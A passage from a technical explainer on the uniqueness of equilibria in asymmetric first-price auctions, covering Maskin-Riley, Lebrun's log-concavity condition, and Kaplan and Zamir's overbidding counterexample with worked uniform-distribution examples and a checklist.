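This step relies mainly on two observations. The first is that no bidder can be alone in a range of winning bids, because they could bid less within that range and win just as often. The second is that the bids must satisfy two inequalities. Suppose a bid of b is best at value v and a slightly higher bid b + h is best at a slightly higher value. At value v, the bidder must not gain by raising the bid to b + h, which puts an upper limit on how much the increase improves the chance of winning. At the higher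 value, the bidder must not gain by lowering the bid to b, which gives a lower limit. As h shrinks, the two limits converge, which gives the first-order condition.

Now let G₁(b) = F₁(v₁(b)) be the probability that bidder 1 bids b or less, and define G₂ in the same way. For risk-neutral bidders, the first-order conditions become

(log G₁)′ = 1/(v₂ − b) and (log G₂)′ = 1/(v₁ − b).

The lowest winning bid comes next. It lies between the two bidders' lowest possible values, so if these are equal, it equals them too. If they differ, let bidder 1 be the one with the higher lowest value, a. The lowest winning bid is then the bid that maximises

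F₂(b)(a − b),

or the largest such bid if there are several. This is what bidder 1 would expect to earn at value a if bidder 2 always bid their full value. Bidder 2 never bids more than that, so bidder 1 can secure at least this payoff with any bid, and earns exactly this payoff at the lowest winning bid. With values uniform on [0.5, 1.5] for bidder 1 and [0,1] for bidder 2, the expression is b(0.5 − b), so the lowest winning bid is 0.25.

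The formula depends only on the distributions, so the lowest winning bid is the same in every equilibrium. The values of G₁ and G₂ at that bid are also the same.

Suppose there were two equilibria, H with a higher top bid and L with a lower one. At L's top bid, G₁ and G₂ both equal 1 in L but are below 1 in H, because in H each bidder sometimes bids above that level.

This ordering also holds at every lower bid. Otherwise, there would be a highest bid at which it failed, say because G₁ took the same value in both equilibria. G₂ would still be smaller in H, since two solutions that agree on both G₁ and G₂ at one bid agree everywhere. A smaller G₂ means that the value v₂ at which bidder 2 makes this bid is lower, so the profit margin v₂ − b is smaller and G₁ grows faster in H. Just above this bid, G₁ would then be larger in H than in L, which contradicts the ordering at higher bids.

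So bidder 2's margin is smaller in H at every bid the two equilibria share, and log G₁ rises faster in H at those bids. The ratio of G₁ in L to G₁ in H therefore grows as the bid falls. Suppose, for example, that bidder 1 in H bids no more than L's top bid 90% of the time. At that bid, G₁ is 1 in L and 0.9 in H, so the ratio is 1.11, and it must be at least as large at the lowest winning bid. But G₁ is the same positive number in both equilibria there, so the ratio is 1. This contradiction proves that the top bid is unique.

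The rest follows from a standard theorem on differential equations. At the top bid both bidders have their highest values and positive margins, so only one solution passes through that point. (Maskin and Riley's text gives the logarithms of G₁ and G₂ at the top bid as 1, but they are 0.)

If the lowest winning bid equals the weaker bidder's highest value, as in the example with [0,1] and [3,4], the stronger bidder always bids that amount and there is nothing left to solve. For uniform distributions, Kaplan and Zamir show that this happens whenever the stronger bidder's lowest value is at least twice the weaker bidder's highest value, minus the weaker bidder's lowest value. This threshold is 2 when the weaker bidder's values are distributed on [0,1].

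### A direct proof for one pair of uniform distributions

Let bidder 1's value be uniform on [0, 1/2] and bidder 2's on [0,1]. This is the earlier example with [0,1] and [0,2] at half the scale, and the algebra that produced its solution also proves that the solution is the only one. According to Kaplan and Zamir, a 1967 paper by Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik showed that every equilibrium of such an auction has smooth, increasing bid functions, except in trivial cases where one bidder always wins. Every equilibrium must therefore solve the two differential equations from that example. As before, adding them shows that v₁v₂ − b(v₁ + v₂) is zero at every bid. At the top bid the values are 1/2 and 1, so

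1/2 − (3/2)b = 0

and the top bid is 1/3. Nothing in this calculation depends on which equilibrium we started with, so every equilibrium has a top bid of 1/3. The equations then determine the rest of both functions:

v₁(b) = 2b/(1 + 3b²) and v₂(b) = 2b/(1 − 3b²).

With a different top bid, the expression v₁v₂ − b(v₁ + v₂) is still constant, but no longer zero. It equals (v₁ − b)(v₂ − b) − b², so the product of the two margins is b² plus a constant. With a top bid of 0.36, the constant is −0.04 and the product reaches zero at a bid of 0.2. One of the bidders would then bid their full value of 0.2 and earn nothing, although a lower bid would sometimes win at a profit.

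With a top bid of 0.32, the constant is 0.02, so v₁ and v₂ are both positive at a bid of zero. Both bidders would then bid zero over a range of values and often tie, so either could gain by bidding slightly more. As in the general proof, a higher top bid makes the margins smaller at every bid, and they are zero at a bid of zero only when the top bid is 1/3.

The same method works with a minimum bid, but the constant changes. If the minimum bid is 0.1, both values are 0.1 at the lowest winning bid, so the constant is −0.01 and the top bid is 0.34. Kaplan and Zamir use the same identity to find the top bid for any two uniform distributions.

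### The trouble at the lower end

Maskin and Riley's proof works down from the top bid because the lower end is badly behaved. The first-order condition for bidder 1 can also be written in terms of the slope of their bid function, which equals

(F₁′/F₁) × (v₂ − b).

When all the bidders have the same lowest value and that value has zero probability, both F₁ and the margin v₂ − b are zero there. The first factor is then infinite, so the slope is infinity times zero, which is indeterminate. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Supplement to "Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions"*, encounter the same singularity in an auction with risk-averse bidders when the minimum bid is too low to matter. They avoid it by treating the bid as a function of the value's percentile.

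The uniform example shows the consequence. For every number k, the functions

v₁(b) = 2b/(1 + kb²) and v₂(b) = 2b/(1 − kb²)

solve both differential equations and start at zero. Infinitely many solutions therefore satisfy the lower boundary condition, and they are almost indistinguishable near it. At a bid of 0.01, v₁ is 0.02 when k = 0 and 0.019994 when k = 3.

Only k = 3 gives both bidders the same highest bid. With k = 0, for example, both bid half their value, so bidder 1 never bids above 1/4 while bidder 2 bids up to 1/2. Bidder 2 could then lower every bid above 1/4 to 1/4 and still win.

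The singularity also removes the contradiction at the end of Maskin and Riley's proof. If the lowest value has zero probability for both bidders, G₁ and G₂ fall to zero at the bottom in every equilibrium, and two functions can do this while one stays 11% above the other.

With two bidders, it is enough for one of them to have a positive probability at the bottom, because the proof gets its contradiction from G₁ alone. This also covers many auctions with different lower endpoints. In the example with values on [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], the bidder on [0, 1] has a value below the lowest winning bid with probability 1/4.

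With more bidders, the argument still works if one of them has no mass point (a value with positive probability) at the bottom. We can apply it to that bidder's chance of winning, which depends only on the others' distributions. Lebrun (1999) writes in *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Equilibrium in First Price Auctions* that a simple proof already existed for this case, where the lowest acceptable bid is a mass point of every distribution "except possibly one".

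### Lebrun's condition

With two or more distributions that have no mass point at the bottom, the proof needs something else. In his 1999 paper on any number of bidders, Lebrun had already given sufficient conditions for uniqueness in the special case where every bidder has one of two such distributions. This case can arise when some members of a group of identical bidders form a cartel and bid as one, because the cartel's value is the highest of its members' values and so has a different distribution from each remaining bidder's value.

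The general condition for uniqueness is strict log-concavity, which a distribution F satisfies near a point if F′/F is strictly decreasing there. *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2006) shows that the equilibrium is unique if this condition holds at the highest of the bidders' lower endpoints. For values uniform on [0,1] and [0.5, 1.5], that endpoint is 0.5.

Lebrun describes the proof as "a simple geometric argument". Such an argument is possible for two bidders with the same lower endpoint and no minimum bid. We can draw each equilibrium as a pair of curves, with each bid on the horizontal axis and the value of the bidder who makes it on the vertical axis. All the curves start on the 45-degree line, where bid equals value, and lie above it at higher bids. If there are two equilibria, H and L, then each of L's curves lies above the corresponding curve of H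 by the ordering result, which does not need a mass point.

Suppose we now slide L's curves up along the 45-degree line by adding the same small amount to every bid and every value. The profit margins stay the same. Each shifted curve starts on the line at a point where H's curves are already above the line, so it starts below H's curve. If the shift is small enough, the shifted curve is still above H's curve further up, so it must cross H's curve from below.

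Take the highest bid at which a shifted curve meets H's curve for the same bidder, say bidder 1. The slope of bidder 1's curve is

v₁′ = 1/((F₁′/F₁)(v₂ − b)).

At the meeting point, bidder 2's shifted curve is at least as high as H's, so the margin v₂ − b is at least as large as in H. The shifted curve also keeps the slope it had at a lower value, where F₁′/F₁ is larger because F₁ is strictly log-concave. The first effect makes the shifted curve no steeper than H's, and the second makes it strictly flatter. The shifted curve therefore lies below H's just above the meeting point. This contradicts the assumption that it lies above H's from there on, so H and L cannot both exist.

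The condition is mild for bidders who share a lower endpoint. F′/F is 1/v for a uniform distribution on [0,1] and k/v for F(v) = vᵏ, and both decrease everywhere. The condition also holds for any distribution whose density does not rise near its lower endpoint, because F rises there while F′ does not.

If a distribution has no mass point at its lower endpoint, log F falls to minus infinity there, so F′/F must be unbounded near the endpoint. Such a distribution violates the condition only if F′/F repeatedly stops decreasing at points arbitrarily close to the endpoint. A distribution built to do this would look odd, but one fitted to data with a flexible method might have smaller irregularities that are worth checking.

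The uniqueness argument needs more care when the bidders' supports have different lower endpoints, because the relevant point then lies inside some of the supports. F is already positive there, so a steeply rising density can make F′/F increase. With only two bidders, the argument based on the probability of being below the lowest winning bid still applies.

### Three or more bidders

With two bidders, both must have the same top bid, since neither has a reason to bid more than the other ever does. But a third bidder's top bid can be lower. If two bidders have values up to 1 and the third never has a value above 0.1, the third's top bid will be far below the others'. The proof then has no common top bid to start from.

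Maskin and Riley add two conditions to prevent bidders from having different top bids: all bidders have the same highest possible value, and bidders with the same value have the same preferences. Suppose that bidder 3 stopped at a lower top bid than bidder 1. At the highest value, bidder 1 is willing to raise their bid from bidder 3's top bid to their own. Bidder 3 would gain more from the same increase, because bidder 1 already beats bidder 3 every time at the lower bid, whereas bidder 3 does not always beat bidder 1. The increase costs both the same, so bidder 3 should make it too.

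One bidder might also leave a gap, skipping a range of bids that the others use. A bidder on the edge of a gap would have to be indifferent between its two ends. Maskin and Riley rule this out by assuming that bidders are risk-neutral or risk-averse and that absolute risk aversion does not increase with a bidder's value. Under these assumptions, once the payoff starts to fall inside the gap, it keeps falling, so the bid at the far end cannot be equally good.

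With these conditions, the two-bidder proof needs only one change. For n risk-neutral bidders,

(log Gᵢ)′ = [Σ 1/(vⱼ − b) − (n − 2)/(vᵢ − b)] / (n − 1),

where the sum runs over the other bidders j. If Gᵢ took the same value in both equilibria at some bid, the last term in the square brackets would be the same too, and the smaller margins of the other bidders would again make Gᵢ grow faster in H. For the final contradiction, the proof adds up the logarithms for all the bidders, because a single Gᵢ need not grow faster in H at every bid.

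The requirement of equal upper endpoints is less restrictive than it looks, because an arbitrarily small change, such as giving the weaker bidders a tiny chance of a high value, can make any set of distributions satisfy it. Maskin and Riley add that their method extends readily to different upper endpoints.

*Comparing competition and collusion* (Bajari 2001) proves uniqueness for procurement auctions, in which suppliers with different cost distributions compete and the lowest bid wins. These are first-price auctions in reverse, with low costs corresponding to high values. Maskin and Riley point out that the proof assumes differentiable inverse bid functions, so it does not rule out equilibria of another form. Lebrun's 1999 result that every equilibrium is essentially pure and solves the differential equations rules them out for the auctions it covers. Bajari's paper also describes three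 algorithms for computing the bid functions.

### Two bidders with related information

When bidders' information is related, or the item's value to one bidder depends on what another knows, most available results are for two bidders. *Uniqueness and existence of equilibrium in auctions with a reserve price* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2000) proves uniqueness for a general class of two-player bidding games, including first-price auctions between asymmetric bidders with affiliated signals and a common component in their values. The paper also covers first-price auctions without risk neutrality.

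If the signals are independent, the theorem covers all equilibria. If not, it covers only those in which a higher signal never leads to a lower bid, so a second equilibrium with non-monotone bids remains possible.

*First Price Auctions* (Rodriguez, 1997) addresses this possibility for two bidders with affiliated signals. Its main result is that if the bidders' strategies are piecewise monotone, bids must rise with the signal over the whole range of winning bids, even if the bidders are asymmetric. Piecewise monotone means roughly that a bid function crosses any given bid only finitely many times. The function y² sin(1/y) violates this condition because it oscillates infinitely often near zero.

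The argument starts at the lowest winning bid and works upwards. Suppose that bidder 2's bids rise with their signal up to some bid b₀, and that bidder 1 considers raising their own bid from b₀ to b₁. The increase can benefit bidder 1 only when bidder 2's signal is high, because b₀ then loses and b₁ may win. When bidder 2's signal is low, both bids win and bidder 1 pays more by bidding b₁.

A higher signal for bidder 1 makes high signals for bidder 2 more likely and also raises the item's value to bidder 1. So if raising the bid from b₀ to b₁ is worthwhile at one signal, it is strictly worthwhile at every higher signal. Bidder 1 therefore won't bid b₁ at one signal and b₀ at a higher one. This extends monotone bidding to a small range above b₀, and repeating the step extends it to the top bid. Infinitely many oscillations just above b₀ could make this step fail, which is why Rodriguez restricts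 the strategies.

Rodriguez combines this with Maskin and Riley's earlier theorem on monotone strategies to prove uniqueness for symmetric bidders. If the signals can take only finitely many values, every strategy is piecewise monotone, so the symmetric result covers all equilibria. The published version, *First price auctions* (2000), states that the analysis also applies to asymmetric auctions and does not require risk neutrality. For asymmetric auctions that satisfy the conditions of both papers, Rodriguez's monotonicity result and Lizzeri and Persico's theorem together imply that a second equilibrium can exist only if some bid function oscillates infinitely often. Real bidders are unlikely to behave this way, and a solver that represents bid functions with finitely many numbers could not represent such a function exactly.

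The method does not extend easily to three bidders. Rodriguez gives a counterexample with three affiliated signals, each 0 or 1. A function of the first two signals has the required pattern of losses and gains, but its average falls from 0 to −0.06 when the third signal rises from 0 to 1. Raising the bid could therefore stop being worthwhile as the bidder's own signal rose. In 2003, Maskin and Riley believed their methods could be adapted to related information and more than two bidders, but had not yet explored this.

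### What to verify for a given auction

The following checks are for a first-price auction of one item in which bidders may bid any amount.

1. Are the values private and independent? If not, and there are two bidders, see Lizzeri and Persico and Rodriguez, and note whether the result covers all equilibria or only monotone ones. With three or more bidders, none of the theorems above applies.

2. Is it reasonable to assume that nobody bids above their value? All the uniqueness results for private values above depend on this.

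3. Are the distributions continuous, with bounded supports and no gaps? With finitely many values, a separate proof is necessary. Wang, Shen and Zuo (2020), who compute equilibria for discrete distributions, note that uniqueness there does not follow from the continuous case.

4. Does the minimum bid exceed the lowest possible value of every bidder, or of all but one? If so, the lower end causes no difficulty. The same is true if the lowest acceptable bid is a mass point of all the distributions but one.

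5. If there is no such minimum bid or mass point, find the highest of the lower endpoints and check that each F′/F is strictly decreasing near it. A plot is enough for most textbook distributions. For an estimated distribution, the answer may depend on how the estimate was smoothed, and adding a small minimum bid to the model may be easier than defending the shape of its tail.

6. With three or more bidders and Maskin and Riley's theorem, do all the bidders have the same highest possible value? If they are not risk-neutral, do they have the same preferences at the same value, and does their absolute risk aversion stay constant or fall as the value rises?

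7. If two computed solutions seem to differ, do they differ at or above the lowest winning bid? In the auction with values on [0,1] and [3,4], one program could return s for the weaker bidder and another s², and both would have found the same equilibrium in the sense of the theorems.

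## Kaplan and Zamir's counterexample

The uniqueness theorems rely on the no-overbidding rule, and Kaplan and Zamir constructed an auction in which dropping it allows equilibria with different winners and prices. There is no minimum bid. Bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,5] and bidder 2's is uniform on [6,7], so bidder 2 always values the item more.

Kaplan and Zamir give three equilibria of this auction. Nobody overbids in the first. In the other two, bidder 1 usually bids above their value but never wins with such a bid.

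### The equilibrium without overbidding

Suppose bidder 2 has their lowest value, 6, and bidder 1 always bids their full value. If bidder 2 bids b, they win with probability b/5 and earn b(6 − b)/5 on average. This average is highest at b = 3, which is the lowest winning bid. If bidder 1's value is below 3, they cannot win at a profit, and they bid their value.

For higher bids, the inverse bid functions solve the first-order conditions, which in this auction are

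v₁′(b)(v₂(b) − b) = v₁(b) and v₂′(b)(v₁(b) − b) = v₂(b) − 6.

Adding them and integrating, as in the earlier uniform examples, gives

v₁v₂ = b(v₁ + v₂) − 6b + c,

where c is a constant. At the lowest winning bid, b and v₁ are both 3, so c = 9. At the top bid the values are 5 and 7, so 35 = 6b + 9 and the top bid is 13/3, or about 4.33. Between these two bids, the solution is

v₁(b) = 36 / (24 − 4b + (2/5)(b − 3)e^(9/4 − 3/(b − 3)))

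v₂(b) = 6 + 36 / (40(b − 3)e^(3/(b − 3) − 9/4) − 4b).

For example, bidder 1 bids 4 at a value of about 4.40, and bidder 2 bids 4 at a value of about 6.52.

Neither bidder can gain by deviating. If bidder 2 has value v and bids b below 3, their expected payoff is b(v − b)/5. This rises with b until b = v/2, which is at least 3, so a bid below 3 is never best. Between 3 and 13/3, the first-order conditions ensure that each bidder's payoff rises up to the prescribed bid and falls after it. A bid above 13/3 only raises the price. Bidder 1 would have to pay at least 3 to win, so they cannot profit from winning when their value is below 3.

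### Two equilibria with overbidding

In the second equilibrium, bidder 2 bids v/2 + 1, which ranges from 4 to 4.5. Bidder 1 bids v/2 + 2 if their value is above 4 and v/4 + 3 otherwise. The second formula gives bids from 3 to 4, all above bidder 1's value except when that value is exactly 4. For instance, bidder 1 bids 3.5 with a value of 2.

Suppose bidder 2 considers a bid of b between 3 and 4. It wins with probability 4(b − 3)/5 and earns

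4(b − 3)(v − b)/5

on average. This expression peaks at b = (v + 3)/2, which is at least 4.5, so it is still rising at b = 4. Between 4 and 4.5, the chance of winning is (2b − 4)/5, and the expected payoff (2b − 4)(v − b)/5 peaks at v/2 + 1, the prescribed bid.

Bidder 1 has to bid more than 4 to win. If bidder 1's value v is below 4, winning would lose money, while a losing bid costs nothing. If v is above 4, a bid b between 4 and 4.5 wins with probability 2b − 8, and the expected payoff (2b − 8)(v − b) is highest at b = v/2 + 2.

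In the third equilibrium, bidder 2 always bids 5 and bidder 1 bids v/5 + 4. Bidder 1's bids are spread evenly between 4 and 5, so a bid of b in that range gives bidder 2 an expected payoff of (b − 4)(v − b). This payoff peaks at b = (v + 4)/2, which is at least 5, so bidder 2 bids 5 and wins for certain. Bidder 1 could win only by paying more than 5, and the item is never worth that much to them.

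| Equilibrium | Winning bids | Chance that bidder 1 wins | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 to 13/3 | 0.133 | 3.99 |
| Second | 4 to 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.27 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 5 |

We can check the second row by hand. Bidder 1's value is above 4 a fifth of the time, and both bids are then uniform between 4 and 4.5. Bidder 1 wins half of these auctions, or a tenth of all auctions, and the higher bid averages 4.33. When bidder 1's value is below 4, bidder 2 wins and pays 4.25 on average. Expected revenue is therefore 0.2 × 4.33 + 0.8 × 4.25, or about 4.27.

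The earlier example with values on [0,1] and [3,4] also had many equilibria, but the stronger bidder won and paid 1 in all of them. Here, revenue is 25% higher in the third equilibrium than in the first, and the third is the only one in which the item always goes to the bidder who values it more.

### Why a losing bid can raise the price

Suppose bidder 1's value is 2 and bidder 2's is 6.5. Bidder 1 bids 2 in the first equilibrium, 3.5 in the second and 4.4 in the third. Bidder 2 wins each time but pays about 3.98, 4.25 and 5 respectively.

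Bidder 2 cannot see bidder 1's value or bid, so they have to weigh a lower price against the risk of losing. If bidder 1 always bid their value, bidder 2 could bid 3.25, win 65% of the time and earn about 2.11 on average. In the third equilibrium the same bid never wins, because bidder 1 never bids less than 4. Bidder 2 therefore bids 5 and earns 1.5.

When bidder 1 is sure to lose, overbidding neither lowers nor raises their payoff. With a value of 5, bidder 1 earns 2/3 in the first equilibrium, 1/2 in the second and nothing in the third. Bidder 1 would prefer that bidder 2 bid less, but can't achieve this by changing their own bid in the auction, because bidder 2 responds to what bidder 1 would bid at each possible value.

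### What happens to the uniqueness theorems

The example is consistent with the uniqueness theorems. In their survey, Kaplan and Zamir state Lebrun's 2006 theorem with three alternative conditions, one of which is that one bidder's lower endpoint is higher than all the others'. The example meets this condition, because bidder 2's lower endpoint is 6 and bidder 1's is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees exactly one equilibrium in which nobody bids above their value. Of the three equilibria in the example, only the first has this property.

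Maskin and Riley's proof uses the no-overbidding rule to find the lowest winning bid, by working out what the stronger bidder can secure against a rival who never bids above their own value. In the example, if bidder 1 follows this rule, bidder 2 with a value of 6 can secure an expected payoff of 1.8 by bidding 3, which wins at least 60% of the time. In the second equilibrium, this bidder bids 4, wins 80% of the time and earns only 1.6. Bidding 3 would not earn more, because bidder 1 overbids and a bid of 3 never wins.

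The rest of the argument still works. Once we know the lowest winning bid, the differential equations determine all the higher bids. So the rule is needed here only to fix the lowest winning bid, which can otherwise take a range of values.

### Overbidding as a substitute for a minimum bid

A footnote in Kaplan and Zamir's 2007 paper on uniform distributions contains a simpler version of the idea. Bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's on [4,5]. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 bids their value and bidder 2 bids 1. In another, bidder 1 bids twice their value and bidder 2 bids 2. Kaplan and Zamir note that these outcomes are the same as if the seller had set a minimum bid of 1 or 2, respectively.

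Kaplan and Zamir later developed this observation into four propositions. They call a bid acceptable if it is at least the minimum bid. An equilibrium is standard if no bidder ever makes an acceptable bid above their value, and non-standard if at least one bidder sometimes does. The definitions cover any number of bidders with independent private values and pure strategies.

Two equilibria are equivalent if, for every combination of values, they give the same winner and the same payoffs to the seller and every bidder. Equivalent equilibria can have different bid functions. For example, if bidder 1's value is in [0,1], bidder 2's is in [4,5] and the minimum bid is 1, bidder 1 could bid 0 and bidder 2 would still win with a bid of 1. The same bid functions can also have different outcomes under different minimum bids. If two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], it is an equilibrium for each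 to bid half their value with a minimum bid of 0 and also with a minimum bid of 1, but in the second case the seller never sells the item.

By Proposition 4, every non-standard equilibrium is equivalent to a standard equilibrium of the same auction with a higher minimum bid, m. This m is the supremum of the acceptable bids that bidders make above their own values. Lowering every bid above value to the bidder's value gives the standard equilibrium.

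This doesn't change the outcome, because bids of at least m stay as they were and no bid below m ever wins. If a bid below m did win with positive probability, an overbid between it and m would also win sometimes, and the overbidder would lose money. The overbidder could avoid that loss by bidding their value, so this cannot happen in equilibrium. In the second equilibrium of the main example, bidder 1's overbids approach 4, so m is 4. In the third they approach 5, so m is 5.

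Proposition 1 goes the other way. Take a standard equilibrium with a minimum bid of m, where m lies strictly between the smallest and the largest of the bidders' lower endpoints. For any lower minimum bid, there is an equivalent non-standard equilibrium. The construction leaves the bids of everyone with a value of at least m unchanged and spreads the other bidders' bids evenly over a short interval just below m. If this interval has length ε, a bidder i with value v below m bids

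m − ε + ε · Fᵢ(v)/Fᵢ(m).

The bidder with the largest lower endpoint always has a value above m and bids at least m. Nobody can win with a lower bid, so the outcome is the same as before. A bidder with a value below m could only win by overpaying. Nobody gains by switching to a different bid above m either, because the rivals' bids in that range have not changed.

The one remaining temptation is for a bidder with a value above m to bid less than m when all the rivals' values happen to be lower. With a single rival, a bid of b in the interval earns an amount proportional to

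(b − m + ε)(v − b),

which rises all the way up to m if v is at least m + ε. The interval therefore has to be short enough. With more rivals, a low bid has to beat all of them, so this deviation is even less attractive.

The formula reproduces both of the overbidding equilibria exactly. For m = 4 and ε = 1, bidder 1 with a value below 4 bids 3 + v/4. For m = 5 and ε = 1, they bid 4 + v/5. (Kaplan and Zamir's proof requires ε to be strictly below 1 in the latter case, but the check in the previous section shows that 1 works too.)

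Any pattern of losing bids, even or uneven, works if it leaves bidder 2 with no profitable bid below m. Each outcome can therefore result from many sets of bid functions.

### A continuum of equilibria

In the main example, Proposition 1 applies to every minimum bid m between 0 and 6, not just 4 and 5, so the three equilibria belong to a continuous family.

For m between 3 and 5, we can find the top bid from the same identity as before,

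v₁v₂ = b(v₁ + v₂) − 6b + c.

At the lowest winning bid, b and v₁ are now both m. Substituting this in, the terms with v₂ cancel and c = 6m − m². At the top bid the values are still 5 and 7, so

35 = 6b + 6m − m²

and the top bid is

(35 − 6m + m²)/6.

This is 13/3 for m = 3, 4.5 for m = 4 and 5 for m = 5, as in the three equilibria.

Bidder 1's chance of winning also has a simple formula. Bidder 1 wins with a bid of b if bidder 2's value is below v₂(b), which has probability v₂(b) − 6. Averaging over bidder 1's bids gives

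(1/5) ∫ (v₂ − 6)v₁′ db,

with the integral running from m to the top bid. By the first of the two first-order conditions, v₁′v₂ is the derivative of bv₁. At the top bid b̄, bv₁ equals 5b̄, and at the lowest winning bid it equals m². Bidder 1's chance of winning is therefore

(5b̄ − m² − 6(5 − m))/5 = (m − 1)(5 − m)/30.

For m = 3, 4 and 5 the result is 0.133, 0.1 and 0, which matches Kaplan and Zamir's figures.

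Revenue has no such simple formula, but numerical integration gives about 4.06 for m = 3.5 and 4.59 for m = 4.5. The equilibrium for m = 4 has linear bid functions because it belongs to the linear family in Kaplan and Zamir's 2007 paper. Most of the other equilibria are as complicated as the first.

When m is between 5 and 6, bidder 1's value is always below m. Bidder 2 bids m, wins for certain and pays m. Bidder 1's losing bids must be close enough to m to keep bidder 2 from bidding less. For m = 5.5, bidder 1 could bid 5 + v₁/10, where v₁ is bidder 1's value, so these bids lie between 5 and 5.5. If bidder 2's value is v₂, a bid of b in this range gives bidder 2 an expected payoff of 2(b − 5)(v₂ − b), which increases in b up to 5.5 even if v₂ is 6.

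As m approaches 6, bidder 1's bids have to bunch up more and more tightly. When bidder 2's value is 6, bidding m earns 6 − m. A lower bid b must not earn more, so the fraction of bidder 1's bids below b can be at most

(6 − m)/(6 − b).

For m = 6 this fraction is zero, so bidder 1 would always have to bid at least 6. If bidder 2 also bid 6, they would tie, and bidder 1 would win half the time at a loss. With random tie-breaking, the price can therefore be any amount that is at least 5 and less than 6.

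Values of m below 3 give the same outcome as the first equilibrium. For example, with m = 2, bidder 1 could bid between 1.5 and 2 whenever their value is below 2. Some of these bids exceed bidder 1's value, so the equilibrium is non-standard, but bidder 2 still never bids below 3, so these bids always lose.

Together, the propositions imply that the family contains every possible pure-strategy outcome. Proposition 4 matches each non-standard equilibrium to a standard equilibrium with some minimum bid m, and the uniqueness theorems show that this standard equilibrium is unique. Since m must be below 6, the possible outcomes correspond to the lowest winning bids from 3 up to but not including 6.

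A computer search that lets bidder 1 overbid could return any member of this family, each with zero utility loss. Excluding overbidding leaves only the first equilibrium's outcome.

### When the extra equilibria cannot arise

An overbid is safe only if some rival is certain to beat it. Suppose a bidder makes an acceptable bid b that exceeds both their own value and every rival's lower endpoint. With positive probability, all the rivals' values are below b. In that case, either the overbidder wins or a rival wins by bidding at least b, and the winner makes a loss, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

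Proposition 2 follows directly. If the minimum bid is above every bidder's lower endpoint, every acceptable bid is too, so there are no non-standard equilibria. (The proof in Kaplan and Zamir's 2011 draft concludes that the original overbidder wins. A rival could overbid by even more, but that rival would then be the one who loses money.)

The minimum bid has to be strictly above the lower endpoints. Kaplan and Zamir give an example with two bidders whose values are uniform on [1,2], a third whose value is uniform on [0, 1/2], and a minimum bid of 1. The first two bid (v + 1)/2 and the third always bids 1. The equilibrium is non-standard because the third bidder makes an acceptable bid above their value, but they have no effect on the outcome because at least one of the others always bids more than 1.

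When the minimum bid is above every lower endpoint, the seller sometimes keeps the item because all the values are too low. By Proposition 3, no non-standard equilibrium with a different minimum bid can reproduce this outcome. Non-standard equilibria require a minimum bid no higher than the largest lower endpoint. In some of the cases where the seller would have kept the item, a bidder's value is above this lower minimum bid, and that bidder would rather bid slightly below their value than let the item go unsold. Overbidding can therefore raise the price as a minimum bid would, but it cannot prevent a sale in these cases.

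In a symmetric auction, all bidders' values have the same lower endpoint. Anyone who bids above their value also bids above this endpoint, so the same argument excludes overbidding. Kaplan and Zamir state this result for symmetric auctions, but it requires only that the lower endpoints be equal. It therefore also covers asymmetric auctions such as the one with values on [0,1] and [0,2], where dropping the no-overbidding rule does not create new equilibria.

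If the lower endpoints of the bidders' value distributions are equal, or if the minimum bid is above all of them, a uniqueness result that assumes no overbidding also holds without that assumption. If one bidder's lowest value is well above the others', uniqueness may depend on the assumption.

### What the seller gains

Kaplan and Zamir show that, with two bidders, a non-standard equilibrium brings in more revenue than the standard one. They rely on another of their papers from 2011, which proves that raising a binding minimum bid raises both bidders' bids at every value high enough for them to take part. By Proposition 4, overbidding has the same effect as raising the minimum bid. A higher minimum bid normally risks losing the sale, but here the stronger bidder's value is always high enough to meet it.

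The draft's claim that revenue is strictly higher holds only if the equivalent minimum bid is binding, which in the main example means above 3. If bidder 1 only overbids at levels that bidder 2 would never have considered, revenue stays at 3.99.

Kaplan and Zamir conclude that when a non-standard equilibrium exists, the seller has set the minimum bid too low. In the example, the best minimum bid is 6, because bidder 2 then always buys the item for 6. At any higher minimum bid m, the item sells with probability 7 − m, so expected revenue is m(7 − m), which is less than 6. A minimum bid of 6 also removes the uncertainty about which equilibrium the bidders will play. A minimum bid of 4 would not, because every equilibrium in the family with m above 4 would remain. However, a seller can only choose the minimum bid this precisely if they know the distributions.

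Kaplan and Zamir revised the abstract of their 2011 draft for the article published in 2015. They added that the no-overbidding assumption amounts to eliminating weakly dominated strategies, and that the extra equilibria yield higher revenue, which the draft presents as a corollary for two bidders. They also changed the claim that the extra equilibria can arise only under asymmetry to say that they require "certain types of asymmetry". This is more accurate, because different distributions with the same lower endpoint are not enough.

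### Should dominated bids be excluded?

One objection to the extra equilibria is that bidder 1 has no good reason to overbid. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) calls the no-overbidding assumption standard in the literature and justifies it on the grounds that overbidding is weakly dominated. A bidder with any doubt about what the others will do should therefore avoid it.

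Kaplan and Zamir had raised a version of this objection themselves, noting in their 2007 paper that a trembling-hand argument, which allows for a small chance that bidders make mistakes, could eliminate such equilibria. Suppose that in the third equilibrium there is a 1% chance that bidder 2 bids at random between 0 and 5. Bidder 1, with a value of 2, is supposed to bid 4.4. This bid would now win 0.88% of the time and lose 2.4 each time it won, for an average loss of about 0.021. Bidding 1 instead would bring an average profit of 0.002, so even this small chance of a mistake makes overbidding a bad idea.

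However, the incentive to stop overbidding is also tiny. Bidder 1 would gain only about 0.023 by switching, and less if mistakes were rarer. A bidder who ignores such small gains could keep overbidding, and an algorithm that stops once the utility loss is small might not correct this either.

Excluding every weakly dominated bid is a stronger requirement than the no-overbidding rule, because bidding exactly one's value is also weakly dominated. It never earns anything, while a slightly lower bid sometimes does. The first equilibrium, as Kaplan and Zamir write it, does not meet this requirement, since bidder 1 bids their full value when it is below 3. Shimoji (2017), in *Revenue Comparison of Discrete Private-Value Auctions via Weak Dominance*, uses the same point for auctions in which values and bids are multiples of a smallest unit. The highest bid that is not weakly dominated in these auctions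 is one unit below the bidder's value, or zero if the value is zero.

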